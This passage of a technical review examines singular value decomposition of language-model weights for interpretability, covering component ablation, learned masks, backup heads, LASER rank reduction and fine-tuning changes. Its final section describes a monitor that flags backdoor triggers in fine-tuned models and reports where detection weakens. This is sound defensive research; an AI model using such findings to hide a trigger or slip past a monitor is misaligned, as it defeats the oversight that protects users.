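W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ = W(I − vᵢvᵢᵀ) = (I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)W.

Projection helps with attention heads, where the model stores W_O and W_V instead of their product, the OV matrix W_O W_V. Replacing W_O with (I − uᵢuᵢᵀ)W_O deletes the i-th component of the OV matrix exactly, where uᵢ is that component's left singular vector.

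Millidge and Black deleted components one at a time from head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2-medium. This head has one component for fire and another for ice. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and measured how each deletion changed that word's log-probability. Deleting the "fire" component lowered it far more than deleting any other, and deleting the "ice" component raised it.

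The rise could not have been predicted from the word list alone. If we ignore later layers and the final normalisation, a component adds σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)(uᵢ · w) to a word's logit, where w is the word's unembedding vector. If vᵢᵀx had had the opposite sign, the "ice" component would have raised the logit of "fire", and deleting it would have lowered that word's probability. The result therefore shows whether the component was raising or lowering the logit of "fire" on this prompt.

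This result comes from one prompt, and layer 22 is so close to the output that the edit could affect little of the rest of the model. Deleting a component from one head or MLP was also rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour, which Millidge and Black attribute to similar processing in many other layers. A lasting edit would need coordinated deletions across layers, and they had no method for choosing which components to delete.

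### Learning which components to keep

Testing components one at a time is slow and can miss behaviour that several share. Ahmad and colleagues instead looked for a small set of components that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task. They decomposed every QK, OV, W_in and W_out matrix of GPT-2 small, with the biases attached, and gave each component a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

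Each prompt has a corrupted partner, a similar prompt with a different answer. If x is a matrix's input on the real prompt and x′ is its input on the corrupted one, the masked matrix outputs

Σₖ σₖ vₖᵀ(mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x′) uₖ.

A component responds to the real prompt when its mask is 1 and to the corrupted prompt when its mask is 0. For QK matrices, the mask instead shrinks the component, because mixing scores from two prompts inside one softmax could produce misleading attention.

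The masks minimise

KL(p ‖ p_masked) + λ Σₖ mₖ.

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. The other term penalises every component kept, with λ set to 0.00015.

Ahmad and colleagues learned separate masks for IOI and two other tasks, Greater-Than and gender pronouns. In Greater-Than, the model must complete a prompt such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the gender pronoun task, it must complete "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

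| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, original | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The chosen components gave a much lower divergence than the largest components or a random selection. Heads already known to be in the IOI circuit tended to have high mask values, while values elsewhere were close to zero.

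Ahmad and colleagues conclude that pruning over 95% of components has minimal impact on Greater-Than and the pronoun task, but only the pronoun results support this. On Greater-Than, exact match was only a third, which presumably means that the masked and original models made the same prediction on a third of prompts. Exact match is a strict measure for this task because any later year is correct, so the masked model may have picked a different correct year. We can't tell how often it did without an accuracy figure.

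The sets are also larger than the percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 components in these matrices, so 8.7% of them would be about 3,200. Outside the QK matrices, the remaining components are still active. They respond to a nearly identical sentence, so they can supply the grammar and the prediction that a name comes next. The masks select the components that carry the difference between the two prompts.

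One component of head 7 in layer 11 has "herself", "her" and "hers" as its top tokens. Its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other gender component listed, yet its mask is almost zero. The dot product of its input with its read vector averages 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so switching to the corrupted prompt changes almost nothing. The component cannot help the model choose between "he" and "she", but it may still add a constant push towards "her", which only deleting the component would reveal.

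### Three roles in head 9.6

Wang and colleagues had classified head 9.6 of GPT-2 small as a name mover. Ahmad and colleagues examined the terms that the head's highly masked QK components add to the attention score, and proposed a separate role for each of three of these components.

| QK component | Terms in the attention score | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 20–25 times as large for the first token as for later ones | Detects the start of the text |
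| 7th | Average of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words like "went" and "gave" | Separates people from actions |
| 28th | 4.05 to 5.68 for first mentions of names, 2.07 to 3.69 for second mentions, 0.50 for "the" | Marks names as important |

The distinction is cleanest in the seventh component. The label for the 28th is less precise than the examples suggest, because "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than some of the repeated names, and "to" scores 1.93.

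None of these roles fully explains how the head finds the right name. In one prompt, the seventh component gives "Jerry" 2.78 or more and "Mary" almost the same, so it helps the head attend to names but not choose between them. That choice depends on signals like those from the S-inhibition heads in *Talking Heads*. The roles' effects are not independent either, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest. All three components feed the same softmax, so a large term for the first token takes attention away from every name.

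The first component of head 10.0 and the first and seventh components of head 9.9 also respond to the start of the text. The 51st component of head 9.9 favours names that appear early and suppresses their repetitions, which is closer to what the indirect object identification (IOI) task requires.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They analyse each matrix separately, so they may miss behaviour that arises from interactions between matrices. They have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to the model's subroutines. The masks can only scale fixed singular vectors, so if a task uses a direction halfway between two read vectors, the mask has to keep both components. The masks also do not establish what each component causes. All the experiments use GPT-2 small and standard benchmark tasks.

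### Scaling components

For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues also changed the OV components directly. On a prompt about a man, they replaced each gender component's vᵢᵀx with its average on prompts about women, and vice versa. They then multiplied the resulting change by up to 20 and added it to the final residual stream. The table shows the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and how many correct predictions switched.

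| Factor | "He" prompts: difference | "He" prompts: switched | "She" prompts: difference | "She" prompts: switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The paper describes the switch as perfect, but a perfect switch on "she" prompts requires more than doubling the change. Pronouns are at the top of the write vectors' word lists, and no later layer can counteract an edit to the final stream, so a large enough change was bound to alter the prediction. The fairest test is to leave the change unscaled, at a factor of 1. At that strength, the components usually determine the answer on "he" prompts, but the rest of the model nearly always preserves the original answer on "she" prompts.

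*CLIP-SVD* uses scaling to adapt a model rather than to explain it. It keeps CLIP's singular vectors fixed and trains only the singular values, which make up 0.04% of the model's parameters. With few labelled examples per task, it achieved state-of-the-art results on 11 natural-image datasets and 10 biomedical ones. Rescaling existing components is evidently enough for a good deal of adaptation. But training adjusts all the singular values together, so the results are little evidence of whether any one component has a meaning of its own.

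### Detector-Effector Units

Xue and Andrzejak study the components of MLP matrices without learning any masks. In their Detector-Effector Units, the read vector (the detector) responds to an input pattern, and the strength of the match determines how much of the write vector (the effector) the unit outputs. Their Subspace Contribution Analysis measures each unit's direct causal contribution to a prediction.

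For a component of W_out, one can write such a contribution down explicitly. If h is the vector of neuron outputs and wₜ is the unembedding vector of token t, the component directly adds

σᵢ(vᵢᵀh)(uᵢ · wₜ)

to the token's logit before the final normalisation. With a singular value of 2, a match of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 between write vector and token, it adds 3. After running the model once, a researcher can rank hundreds of components this way.

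In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the framework identified dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a substitute model, such as sparse autoencoders. It also avoids the substitute model's approximation error. Any exact decomposition of a matrix would avoid that error too, so this is not evidence that singular components are the right units.

A direct contribution also leaves out everything that later layers do with the write vector, and it hardly predicted the actual effects of early MLP components in Manvi and Tajreen's tests. A component with a small direct contribution may strongly affect a later head, while removing one with a large contribution may have little effect on the model's output.

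### Backups

Compensation like that of the backup heads in the IOI circuit also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that in factual recall, removing one attention layer increased another's effect. This was surprising because nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, so robustness to removal would seem to waste parameters.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using general text instead of a narrow task. Later parts of the model made up for some of the lost direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss.

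Some of this repair comes from the final layer normalisation. For example, if the residual stream has length 5 and the head contributes a part of length 3 at right angles to the rest, removing the head leaves a vector of length 4. Normalisation then makes what remains 25% larger than it was with the head in place. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally counteract what the head writes, and do so less once the head is removed.

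Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing other heads on the IOI task. Removing the three main name movers lowered the difference between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads had 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each of the 11 heads separately.

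### Effects that do not add up

Two components can mask each other's importance even if neither changes its behaviour. Suppose a head can attend only to "Mary" or "John", and two of its QK components each add 4 to the score for "Mary" after the usual scaling. The table shows the attention on "Mary" when the other components favour the two names equally and when they give "John" a lead of 6.

| | Other components neutral | "John" ahead by 6 |
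| --- | --- | --- |
| Both components present | 99.97% | 88.1% |
| Either one removed | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| Both removed | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| Sum of the two separate losses | 3.5 points | 152.3 points |
| Actual loss from removing both | 50.0 points | 87.8 points |

In the neutral case, either component is nearly enough by itself, so testing them separately makes both look unimportant. When "John" is ahead, the head needs both, so each seems to account for most of the attention. The components add exactly the same amounts to the score in both cases, and only the rest of the head differs.

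Redundancy also affects learned masks. Keeping only one of several redundant components often gives nearly the same objective value, so a component with a low mask value may still be active in the original model.

Gong and colleagues define the interaction between two parts as the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The interaction is about 46 percentage points in the neutral case above. Measuring it for every pair is impractical because 37,000 components form about 685 million pairs. Larger groups also have interactions.

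Their method, conditional co-ablation, avoids this by starting from a set of parts that the researcher already considers important. It measures the effect of removing each remaining part, both in the intact model and with the chosen set already removed, and ranks the parts by how much the effect grows. This can reveal a completely dormant backup, which looks the same as an irrelevant part when single parts are removed from the intact model.

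On IOI, the ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model performs. They tested only attention heads, but the same comparison would work for any part that adds to the residual stream, including a component of an OV matrix or W_out.

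Interactions also make it risky to use the effects of removing small components one at a time to predict the effect of removing many at once. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes adversarial parameter decomposition, a method of splitting up weights that tests against unfavourable combinations of removals during training.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Deleting a component has the same effect as setting vᵢᵀx to zero on every input, though vᵢᵀx may never be zero on real text. Suppose vᵢᵀx is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. Changing 5 to 3 gives the model the signal for a false statement. Deleting the component changes 5 to 0, which moves the value in the same direction but two and a half times as far.

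Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such changes on one scale. The value on the original prompt is a dose of +1, the value on its partner is −1, and the midpoint is 0. In the example, the midpoint is 4, so deletion is a dose of −4, a severe distortion. For a component with values of 1 and −1, however, deletion is a dose of 0 and a clean test, because it removes only the distinction between the statements.

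A gentler version of deletion keeps the component's average contribution. If x̄ is the average input, adding σᵢ(vᵢᵀx̄)uᵢ to the bias leaves the average output unchanged and removes only the component's variation around its average. But the average over a dataset may not be the midpoint for a particular pair of prompts, so the size of this edit also varies from pair to pair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu questioned whether backups switch on after a failure. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on a true-or-false judgement. They varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, including individual neurons and singular directions. Between doses of +1 and −1, 68 of the 81 contributions changed linearly, whereas a backup triggered by a failure should not respond until the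 signal is weak enough.

Of those 68 directions, 52 were what the paper calls counterweights. They typically push against the correct answer in the intact model and push less as the main neurons' signal weakens. An experimenter who only compares the model before and after a deletion sees the answer recover and may conclude that a backup has switched on. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

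This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the normal range of activations. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and deletion often goes that far, so the straight line cannot predict the effect of every deletion. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because every sampled direction had words for truth or falsity at one end of its word list.

The learned masks partly avoid the problem with setting components to zero. A masked OV or MLP component receives its input from a similar, real prompt, so its own value stays within the usual range. Masked QK components are still set to zero, and mixing components from two prompts can produce a residual stream that no single prompt would.

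## What the size of a singular value says about importance

Removing components one at a time and rerunning the model is slow, so researchers often rank components by singular value and keep or study only the largest. A singular value measures how strongly a component responds to an input along its read vector. It does not show how often such inputs occur or whether any later part of the model uses the component's output.

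### Size, energy and effect on the loss

For an input x, component i writes σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ. The average squared length of this output over real inputs is the component's write energy:

σᵢ² vᵢᵀCvᵢ,

where C is the activation covariance, the matrix of average products of input coordinates. The factor vᵢᵀCvᵢ is the average of (vᵢᵀx)², which is the variance of vᵢᵀx if its mean is zero. A component with a singular value of 10 that reads a direction of variance 0.01 writes an energy of 1. A component with a singular value of 1 that reads a direction of variance 4 writes an energy of 4. The second has a tenth of the singular value and four times the output.

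The write vectors are orthogonal, so the components' energies add up to the average squared length of the matrix's output, even when the components respond to the same inputs. The decomposition can also incorporate C, so that it ranks the components by energy.

High energy doesn't guarantee that a component carries information. The "herself" component of GPT-2 small, for example, responds almost equally to prompts about men and prompts about women. Its write energy on those prompts is at least 285, but the difference between the groups accounts for only about 0.04 of that. Nearly all the rest could be a constant contribution, which a bias could supply equally well.

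The effect on the loss, the error that training minimises, depends on the rest of the network too. If nothing later reads uᵢ, removing the component costs nothing, whatever its energy. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, give a formula for the slope of the loss L with respect to one singular value:

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ,

where G holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of W. One backward pass through the model gives G, and with it the slopes for every component. Removing a component changes the loss by roughly −σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and setting a large singular value to zero is not small. On the text a model trained on, the slopes should also average close to zero for all components, because training would otherwise still be changing them. They are more informative on a new task.

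### Comparing a trained matrix with a random one

Training starts from random numbers, and random matrix theory predicts the singular values of such a matrix. Let W have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m),

and their density at a value ν in that range is

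√((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πms²ν).

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values expected from a large random matrix whose independent entries have mean zero and standard deviation s. With s = 0.02, the range is 0.64 to 1.92 for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the shape of W_out in GPT-2-medium. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, it is 0 to 1.28, so no singular value can fall below the range.

To test a trained matrix, one estimates s from its entries and looks for singular values that the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't predict. These are evidence that training has changed the matrix in the corresponding directions. The test can be run without any text, but it is only valid with the right random model. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, proved that the matrix of attention weights between tokens departs from the law even in a purely random setting,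 because its entries are not independent. The entries of QK and OV matrices are not independent either, because each is a product of two matrices. The test is therefore better suited to W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O separately, although their individual singular values partly depend on an arbitrary choice of inner coordinates.

### Departures at the small end

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, ran this test on BERT, an early Google language model, and on Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They used matrices that hold all of a layer's heads together. In the tenth block of the two newer models, they found singular values outside the predicted range in these places:

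| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W_Q | Large end | Large end |
| W_K, W_V | Large end | Both ends |
| W_O | None of note | None of note |
| W_in (Pythia), W_gate and W_up (Llama) | Both ends | Both ends |
| W_out (Pythia), W_down (Llama) | Both ends | None at the small end |

The large outliers were expected, because earlier work on image models had also found them. The small outliers occur only in non-square matrices, as the law implies. Llama's W_K and W_V are not square, but Pythia's are.

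Staats and colleagues then subtracted the mean activation, computed the eigenvectors of the activation covariance, and took each read vector's highest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. In BERT's W_in, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and dropped in between. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.12. In Pythia, the read vectors with the largest singular values began to align within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest aligned much later.

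A small singular value can be useful because it scales a direction down relative to others. A component with a singular value of 0.5 that reads a direction with a variance of 100 still writes an energy of 25, while a component at the top of the random range, with a singular value of 1.9 and a variance of 1, writes only 3.6. The overlap can't confirm that this happens in these models, because the best-matching eigenvector may be one along which activations hardly vary. Reporting the write energies would show whether it does.

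Removal experiments test importance more directly. Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and set one group at a time to zero in every Pythia matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity the most. For W_Q, W_K and W_V, the increase shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller, but for W_in and W_out, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. The final version of their paper, *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025), also proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

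The Marchenko–Pastur test can locate learning, but a component that looks random may still be necessary. Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a small image classifier at their random starting values and trained only the rest, which gave 46% accuracy. Setting singular values that made up 80% of the frozen layers' total to zero reduced the classifier to guessing, because its later layers had learned to rely on fine details of a random map. The same cut lowered a fully trained classifier's accuracy only from 53.5% to about 50%.

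### LASER

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) improved some models' answers by discarding most of the components of a single matrix. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the share of components to keep, starting from the largest. They tried hundreds of combinations on a fifth of each dataset, picked the most accurate, and tested it on the rest.

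Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, numbered from 0. The best cut was in W_in on all eight tasks.

| Task | Layer | Components kept | Accuracy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact (facts) | 27 | 1% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 5.78 → 5.05 |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 27 | 10% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 3.40 → 3.39 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 24 | 1% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 1.24 → 1.27 |
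| Gender from a biography | 14 | 1% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 3.86 → 4.20 |
| Profession from a biography | 18 | 1% | 75.6% → 82.1% | 4.64 → 4.91 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 26 | 1% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 7 | 80% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 1.02 → 1.01 |
| Wikidata questions | 27 | 1% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 3.52 → 2.86 |

Keeping 1% leaves about 40 of 4,096 components, so the gains on CounterFact and the Wikidata questions are remarkable. Llama 2 7B improved less, from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact and from 59.5% to 62.0% on the Wikidata questions. The same kind of cut in GPT-J's early MLP layers hurt performance, and cuts to attention matrices helped little anywhere.

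The loss got worse on three tasks where accuracy rose, including gender, which had the largest gain. The gender loss of 4.20 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.5% for the right word, down from 2.1%. Accuracy could still rise because the test checked only which of "male" and "female" had the higher probability. Perplexity on the Pile, the text GPT-J trained on, also got slightly worse, rising from 4.8 to 5.0 for cuts to W_in and to 4.9 for cuts to W_out.

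Sharma and colleagues examined what they had removed by running the model with only the small components of the matrix, on questions whose answers LASER had corrected. The model produced common words such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that a matrix holds several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word when all the components are present. Most of the corrected facts appear rarely in the training data.

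Two other results make SVD look less essential to the effect. Removing the layer completely could also beat the original model, though it did not beat the best low-rank version. Setting a matrix's smallest individual weights to zero gave a similar improvement on CounterFact. At least part of the gain seems to come from weakening a late MLP, regardless of the method.

### Generic words and answer formats

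In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose that weakening a late MLP would help because MLPs learn simple associations, such as "the" after "in", while attention learns to use the context. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences where the token after a trigger was the right answer half the time and a fixed noise token the other half. The full model predicted the noise token about half the time, matching its training data. With the second MLP removed, it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.98.

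They found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B on the prompt "Madrid is located in":

| Next word | Full model | After LASER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the" | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| "Spain" | 7.9% | 30.0% |

But the full model goes on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain, so it already had the right country. Chen and colleagues note that it predicts "Spain" without LASER if the prompt ends with "in the country of". If a test scores only the next word, this change in how the model phrases its answer looks like a gain in knowledge. Some of the CounterFact gain may come from such changes, since GPT-J had only one token to answer in.

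Chen and colleagues also proved a result about singular values themselves, for a linear model with two inputs and a noise token. After long training, the full matrix predicts noise as often as it appears in the training data. With only the largest component, the probability of noise goes to zero, so the smallest component must store the noise. This model represents the value matrix of a network without MLPs, so the proof doesn't establish that the small components of GPT-J's MLPs store noise.

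On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the benefit of LASER depended on how many worked examples the prompt included.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

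All three models improved with one or two examples and got worse with four or eight. Worked examples show a model what form an answer should take, so LASER may partly substitute for them.

Sreeram and colleagues, who include one of LASER's original authors, reach a similar view. They chose which matrices to cut by the slope of the loss with respect to each matrix's last twenty singular values, and 100 examples were enough both to compute the slopes and to pick the best cut. They conclude that adapting to a task depends mostly on prompting style. Their largest gain, 24.6 percentage points, came when they decomposed blocks of rows separately. They treat a negative slope as a reason to remove a component, but with their definition of the loss, a negative slope means that enlarging the component would lower the loss. Unless their code reverses the sign, the gains probably come more from trying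 several cuts and keeping the best than from the slopes.

### How both findings can hold

In the Pythia experiments, Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the components from every matrix of one type. LASER's most striking results come from removing 99% of the components of one matrix, usually in a late layer, so they give little evidence about the smallest tenth. Sharma and colleagues also searched for the cut that most improved accuracy on one task, while the Pythia experiments measured perplexity, which covers every word of ordinary text. A component that helps predict "the" can lower perplexity and still reduce accuracy on a question whose answer is "Spain". Where Sharma and colleagues measured perplexity, it rose, as it did in Pythia.

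Staats and colleagues prefer another explanation, that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. In the final version of their paper, they report that the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

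This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because a model can repair the damage during fine-tuning only if the components are removed beforehand. The paper's own Pythia results also show that small components matter in a model that wasn't fine-tuned. Differences in which layers were cut, how much was removed and what was measured are a simpler explanation for the conflict with LASER.

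Accuracy can fall sharply when every matrix is cut at once, which shows how exceptional LASER's choices are. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports results for Llama 2 7B reduced to 90% of its parameters. With a fixed rate of reduction, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, fell from 41.3% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing the ranks by a learned method kept it at 37.8%. The cut is deeper than the 90% figure suggests, because storing k components of an n by n matrix takes about 2nk numbers, so a limit of 0.9n² numbers leaves room for only 45% of the components.

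### Leading subspaces in a network that groks

Small networks allow a more complete test. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained two kinds of network, an MLP with a single hidden layer and a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. These networks grok, meaning they first memorise their training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly.

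For each matrix, Mehendale and Chopra found the smallest number of leading components that kept 99% of test accuracy. They then kept the same number of the smallest components, or a random subspace of that size.

| Matrix | Number kept | Largest | Smallest | Random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, first layer | 89 of 128 | 99.3% | 28.3% | 22.7% |
| Transformer, W_in | 13 of 128 | 99.8% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
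| Transformer, W_out | 9 of 128 | 99.95% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Transformer, embedding | 8 of 97 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Transformer, unembedding | 9 of 98 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 6.0% |

In these networks, unlike in some of Pythia's attention heads, the largest singular values mark the directions that matter most. The evidence is the gap between the scores above 99% and the other two columns, not the high scores themselves, which follow from how the numbers were chosen.

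The number of components that matter depends on the measure. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the number the MLP needed for 99% accuracy fell from about 110 to 65, but keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values still took 122. The right answer's lead over the runner-up had grown, so larger output errors no longer changed the prediction. In the transformer, 8 to 13 components per matrix were enough by either measure.

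Mehendale and Chopra also compared the leading subspaces of different training runs, but only for the MLP's first-layer matrix. They took the span of its top 60 read vectors in each of 15 runs and found that the average cosine of the angles between the spans was 0.466, compared with 0.487 for random subspaces of the same size. However, each pair of runs shared about six of the 60 individual directions with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

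The runs had nonetheless learned closely related solutions. When Mehendale and Chopra rotated one run's hidden activations to match another's, the second run's output layer had 95.8% accuracy on them, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. All the runs represent numbers as waves, but they rely mainly on different frequencies, so the same method of addition uses different directions in each run. A label for the third component in one run may therefore not fit the third component, or any other, in another run.

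## Decomposing the change made by fine-tuning

Separately trained networks can use different directions for the same job, as Mehendale and Chopra's runs did, so subtracting one network's weights from another's is rarely informative. Fine-tuning is different because it starts from an existing model's weights and usually moves them only a little, which keeps the two models' coordinates matched. The difference between the two versions of a matrix,

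ΔW = W_tuned − W_original,

holds only what the new training added to that matrix. For an input x, the tuned matrix outputs W_original x plus ΔWx, and the SVD of ΔW splits the second part into components. Earlier layers have changed too, so x itself may differ between the two models.

### Why the change is often close to low rank

In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a matrix by a multiple of the rank-one matrix gxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the error signal at its output. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that if training repeats one fixed input, the total change has rank one after any number of steps, because x is the same at every step. Real training uses many inputs, but the change can stay close to low rank if the important parts of those inputs share a few directions. The argument is only approximate for optimisers such as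 Adam, which rescale each entry of the update separately.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with less compute and memory than full fine-tuning, keeps the rank of ΔW low. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. ΔW is a multiple of BA, so it has at most r components. A typical r is 8 or 16.

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the change to a weight matrix, but a small fraction of the change's components can still capture most of its effect. In *Task Singular Vectors*, Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder separately on 20 classification tasks. Keeping only the largest 3% of the components of each weight change lowered average accuracy by 1.5%. These tasks were narrow, so broader training may need more components.

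### Subtracting before decomposing

Comparing the SVDs of the full matrices before and after fine-tuning gives a different result from decomposing ΔW. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to every entry of a small matrix. In all three matrices below, the write vectors equal the read vectors.

| Matrix | Rows | Singular values | Read vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (4, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 and 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
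| Change | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | 4 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Tuned | (6, 2) and (2, 3) | 7 and 2 | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) |

Fine-tuning added a single component, whose read vector is not among those of either full matrix. Comparing the first and last rows would wrongly suggest that both original components grew and turned by 27 degrees. Near-ties between singular values in the original matrix make this comparison even less reliable. However, the full matrices do show how the added component combines with the original ones, which ΔW alone cannot show.

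### Monitoring a model along the change

Zhong and Raghunathan used ΔW to look for backdoors, behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They decomposed the changes to each layer's attention and MLP output matrices and kept the first 20 write vectors from each matrix. As the tuned model ran, they measured the cosine similarity between every token's residual stream and each of these vectors. They recorded the highest and lowest values on ordinary conversations, then flagged any text with a value outside those ranges.

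If the method monitors t directions and has already seen n − 1 ordinary texts, the chance of wrongly flagging the next ordinary text is at most about 2t/n, since that text is equally likely to have any rank on each direction. The method skips the last three layers, which leaves about 1,160 monitored directions in a 32-layer Llama 2 model. With 45,000 texts, the bound is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, probably because the same odd texts produce record values on many directions at once.

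The table gives results for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Rows that cover several models or checkpoints (copies saved during training) show averages.

| Training | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 27% | 67% |
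| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% |
| Full, 3 models with 5 checkpoints each | One word | 100% | 100% |
| Full, 3 models with 5 checkpoints each | Two words together | 100% | 100% |
| Full, 3 models with 5 checkpoints each | Either of two words | 93% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning, 5 models | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93% to 100%, but one of their nine set-ups reached only 67%. They attribute the low rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a new model with rarer trigger words, the final rate rose only to 70%, so common triggers are probably not the main cause.

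In one of the reinforcement-learning models, a single vector, the twelfth write vector of layer 4's attention change, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The rates in the table, however, are for the whole set of directions, since an unusual value on any of them raises a flag. Rotating each group of 20 vectors at random within its span and repeating the test would show whether the individual vectors from SVD matter or only the space they span. The monitor also doesn't use the read vectors, so a high value shows that the residual stream contains an unusual amount of uᵢ but doesn't identify what wrote it there.

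The labels are less clear than the detection rates. GPT-5.1 labelled each direction in three instruction-tuned models by summarising the texts at both ends, and many directions mixed several subjects. The most extreme text for one Llama direction was about Chinese politics, but the others included programming help and Japanese translation. Some labels did predict behaviour. Qwen 2.5 had 26 labels mentioning emojis, compared with one or two for the other models, and it used emojis in 50% of test replies, against 26% and 6% for the others.

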